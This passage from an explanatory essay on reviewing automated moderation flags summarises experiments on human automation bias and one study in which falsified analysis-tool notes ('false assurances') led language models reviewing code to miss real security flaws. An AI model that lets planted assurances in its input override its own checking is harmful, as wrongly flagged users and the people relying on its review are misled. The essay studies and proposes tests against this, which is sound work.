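These results suggest that asking for an independent verdict isn't enough if the reviewer can revise it after seeing the flag. A platform could instead lock the first answer and send any disagreement with the machine to somebody else. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, using the AI's output as a second opinion and having a third party settle disputes. The extra work depends on how often the machine's flags are right. In the explosives queue, where 95 percent are right, the careful reviewer disagreed with only 68 of 1,000 flags. In the base-rate example, a careful reviewer would disagree with about three-quarters of them, so that platform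 would do better to fix its detector first.

Other experiments found more lasting benefits from judging first. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that trainee teachers who judged first were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes in their final teaching plans. These trainees had to write a plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's advice, whereas people in Agudo's experiments only picked a rating. The written plan and reason may have given the trainees something firmer to compare the advice with.

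### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways to make people reflect before they accept an AI's advice. Their 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and some had no AI.

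| Design | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forced reflection | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who never saw its suggestion. The three designs worked about equally well. People who enjoy mental effort gained more on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, so a company might get different results from different reviewers.

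Overall accuracy barely changed. Since people did 19 points better when the AI was wrong, they must have done roughly five points worse when it was right. In a review queue, that drop would mean missed abuse. If moderators responded to forced reflection as these participants did, the results would differ greatly between the two invented queues.

| Queue | Extra innocent users cleared | Extra violators cleared |
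|---|---|---|
| Explosives: 1,000 flags, 95% right | About 10 | About 48 |
| Rare breaches: 59,450 flags, 16% right | About 9,500 | About 475 |

Decisions about meals are a poor substitute for decisions about bans, so the exact numbers mean little. The difference between the queues is more reliable, because making reviewers more sceptical helps most where most flags are wrong. For the explosives queue, a company might reasonably reserve the slower review for permanent bans.

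Forced reflection also takes time. A 30-second delay on each post would have kept the Facebook moderator who judged up to 400 posts a day waiting for up to three hours and 20 minutes. People also tend to dislike the designs that help them. Buçinca and colleagues found that the more participants liked and trusted a design, the worse they did with it when the AI was wrong. A company that chose its review screen by asking moderators which they preferred could easily pick the one that produced the most wrongful bans.

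Adding an explanation to the flag is cheaper, but it can make decisions worse. The EDPS paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from software. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a simple explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a general warning that the AI makes mistakes may work better.

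### Monitors with nothing to add

Getting people to disagree with the machine helps only if they disagree when it is wrong. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how well American students did on a maths test. Each participant saw a short profile of the student and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Some had to accept the prediction, while others could adjust it.

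The people who could adjust predictions changed 63 percent of them, but they changed those with large errors slightly less often than the rest. They adjusted 60 percent of the predictions that were at least 26 percentile points off and 64 percent of those with smaller errors. When they adjusted a prediction with a large error, they also changed it by less. Their final answers were off by an average of 18.0 percentile points, compared with 17.4 when nobody could intervene.

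The monitors did little damage, but they were supposed to improve the predictions. A likely reason they didn't is that they saw only the information the model had used and never learned how accurate their changes were. In a trial at Georgia State University, cited by Lee and colleagues, student advisers worked with an algorithm's warnings, and about two-thirds of their interventions seemed to draw on information the algorithm didn't have. A moderator who sees only the flagged photograph is closer to the Swiss participants than to these advisers.

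People still liked being able to adjust the model's predictions. They were more willing to use the model when they could, and more confident in the less accurate results. This supports Ben Green's worry that human oversight can make a system more acceptable without making it better.

### An AI as the second reviewer

A language model could reread every ban blind, at a fraction of the cost of a person. Human reviewers could then start with the bans it disagreed with. The company would still need the 1,825 cases to estimate its error rate, because cases chosen by a model are not a random sample.

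The model might also defer to the flag. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how language models treat another tool's findings when they check code for security flaws. It used pairs of functions, which are short blocks of code, with one flawed version and one repaired version in each pair. The models read the code along with notes from an analysis tool. The researchers had falsified some of these notes, either to describe a safety check that didn't exist (a false assurance) or to report that an existing check was missing (a false alarm). The study covered 11 model set-ups from four Chinese companies and 16,572 code reviews.

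False assurances lowered the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and sometimes improved it. One DeepSeek model correctly cleared 67 percent of the repaired functions when the notes were true and 79 percent when they contained a false alarm. The models seem to have responded to false alarms by looking for the supposedly missing check and finding it, but had less reason to keep looking after an assurance. When the researchers explicitly asked the same DeepSeek model to check the false assurances, it refuted about three-quarters of them.

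This result gives wrongly banned users only limited reassurance, because the models were often wrong even without being misled. In the first four set-ups, models cleared between 32 and 79 percent of repaired functions despite a false alarm. A wrong flag on an account resembles a false alarm, so at the lower end an innocent user would have had a poor chance of being cleared.

Security code is also only an analogy for account appeals. Liu and Gao designed each false note so that a model could disprove it from the code it was given, whereas Mark's photographs alone could not have disproved the flag on his account. Checking whether code contains a safety check is also a narrower task than judging whether a picture is satire or a job advertisement is real. An appeal file may contain assurances too, such as a note that "a specialist has reviewed the context", which could discourage a model from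 looking at the context again, although the study didn't test this.

To make the models more sceptical, researchers told them to treat the tool's assurances as unverified claims. This raised accuracy by 18 points in one set of functions, but by much less, and not significantly, in another. Moving the checking into a separate step worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then decided using a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54 to 66 percent. A second model gained six points, which could have been chance. The extra step doubled the number of model runs.

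A marketplace could also use the separate step to help its human reviewers, by having an AI list the assumptions behind a flag and check them against the whole page. For the tea, the list would show the assumption that the product explodes next to the brewing instructions that contradict it.

Liu and Gao's method would also be a good way to test any AI that handles appeals. The company could give it the same innocent account three times: once with no flag, once with a flag, and once with a flag and a note that a person had confirmed it. If the verdict changes, the AI is following the earlier decision and should not review it.
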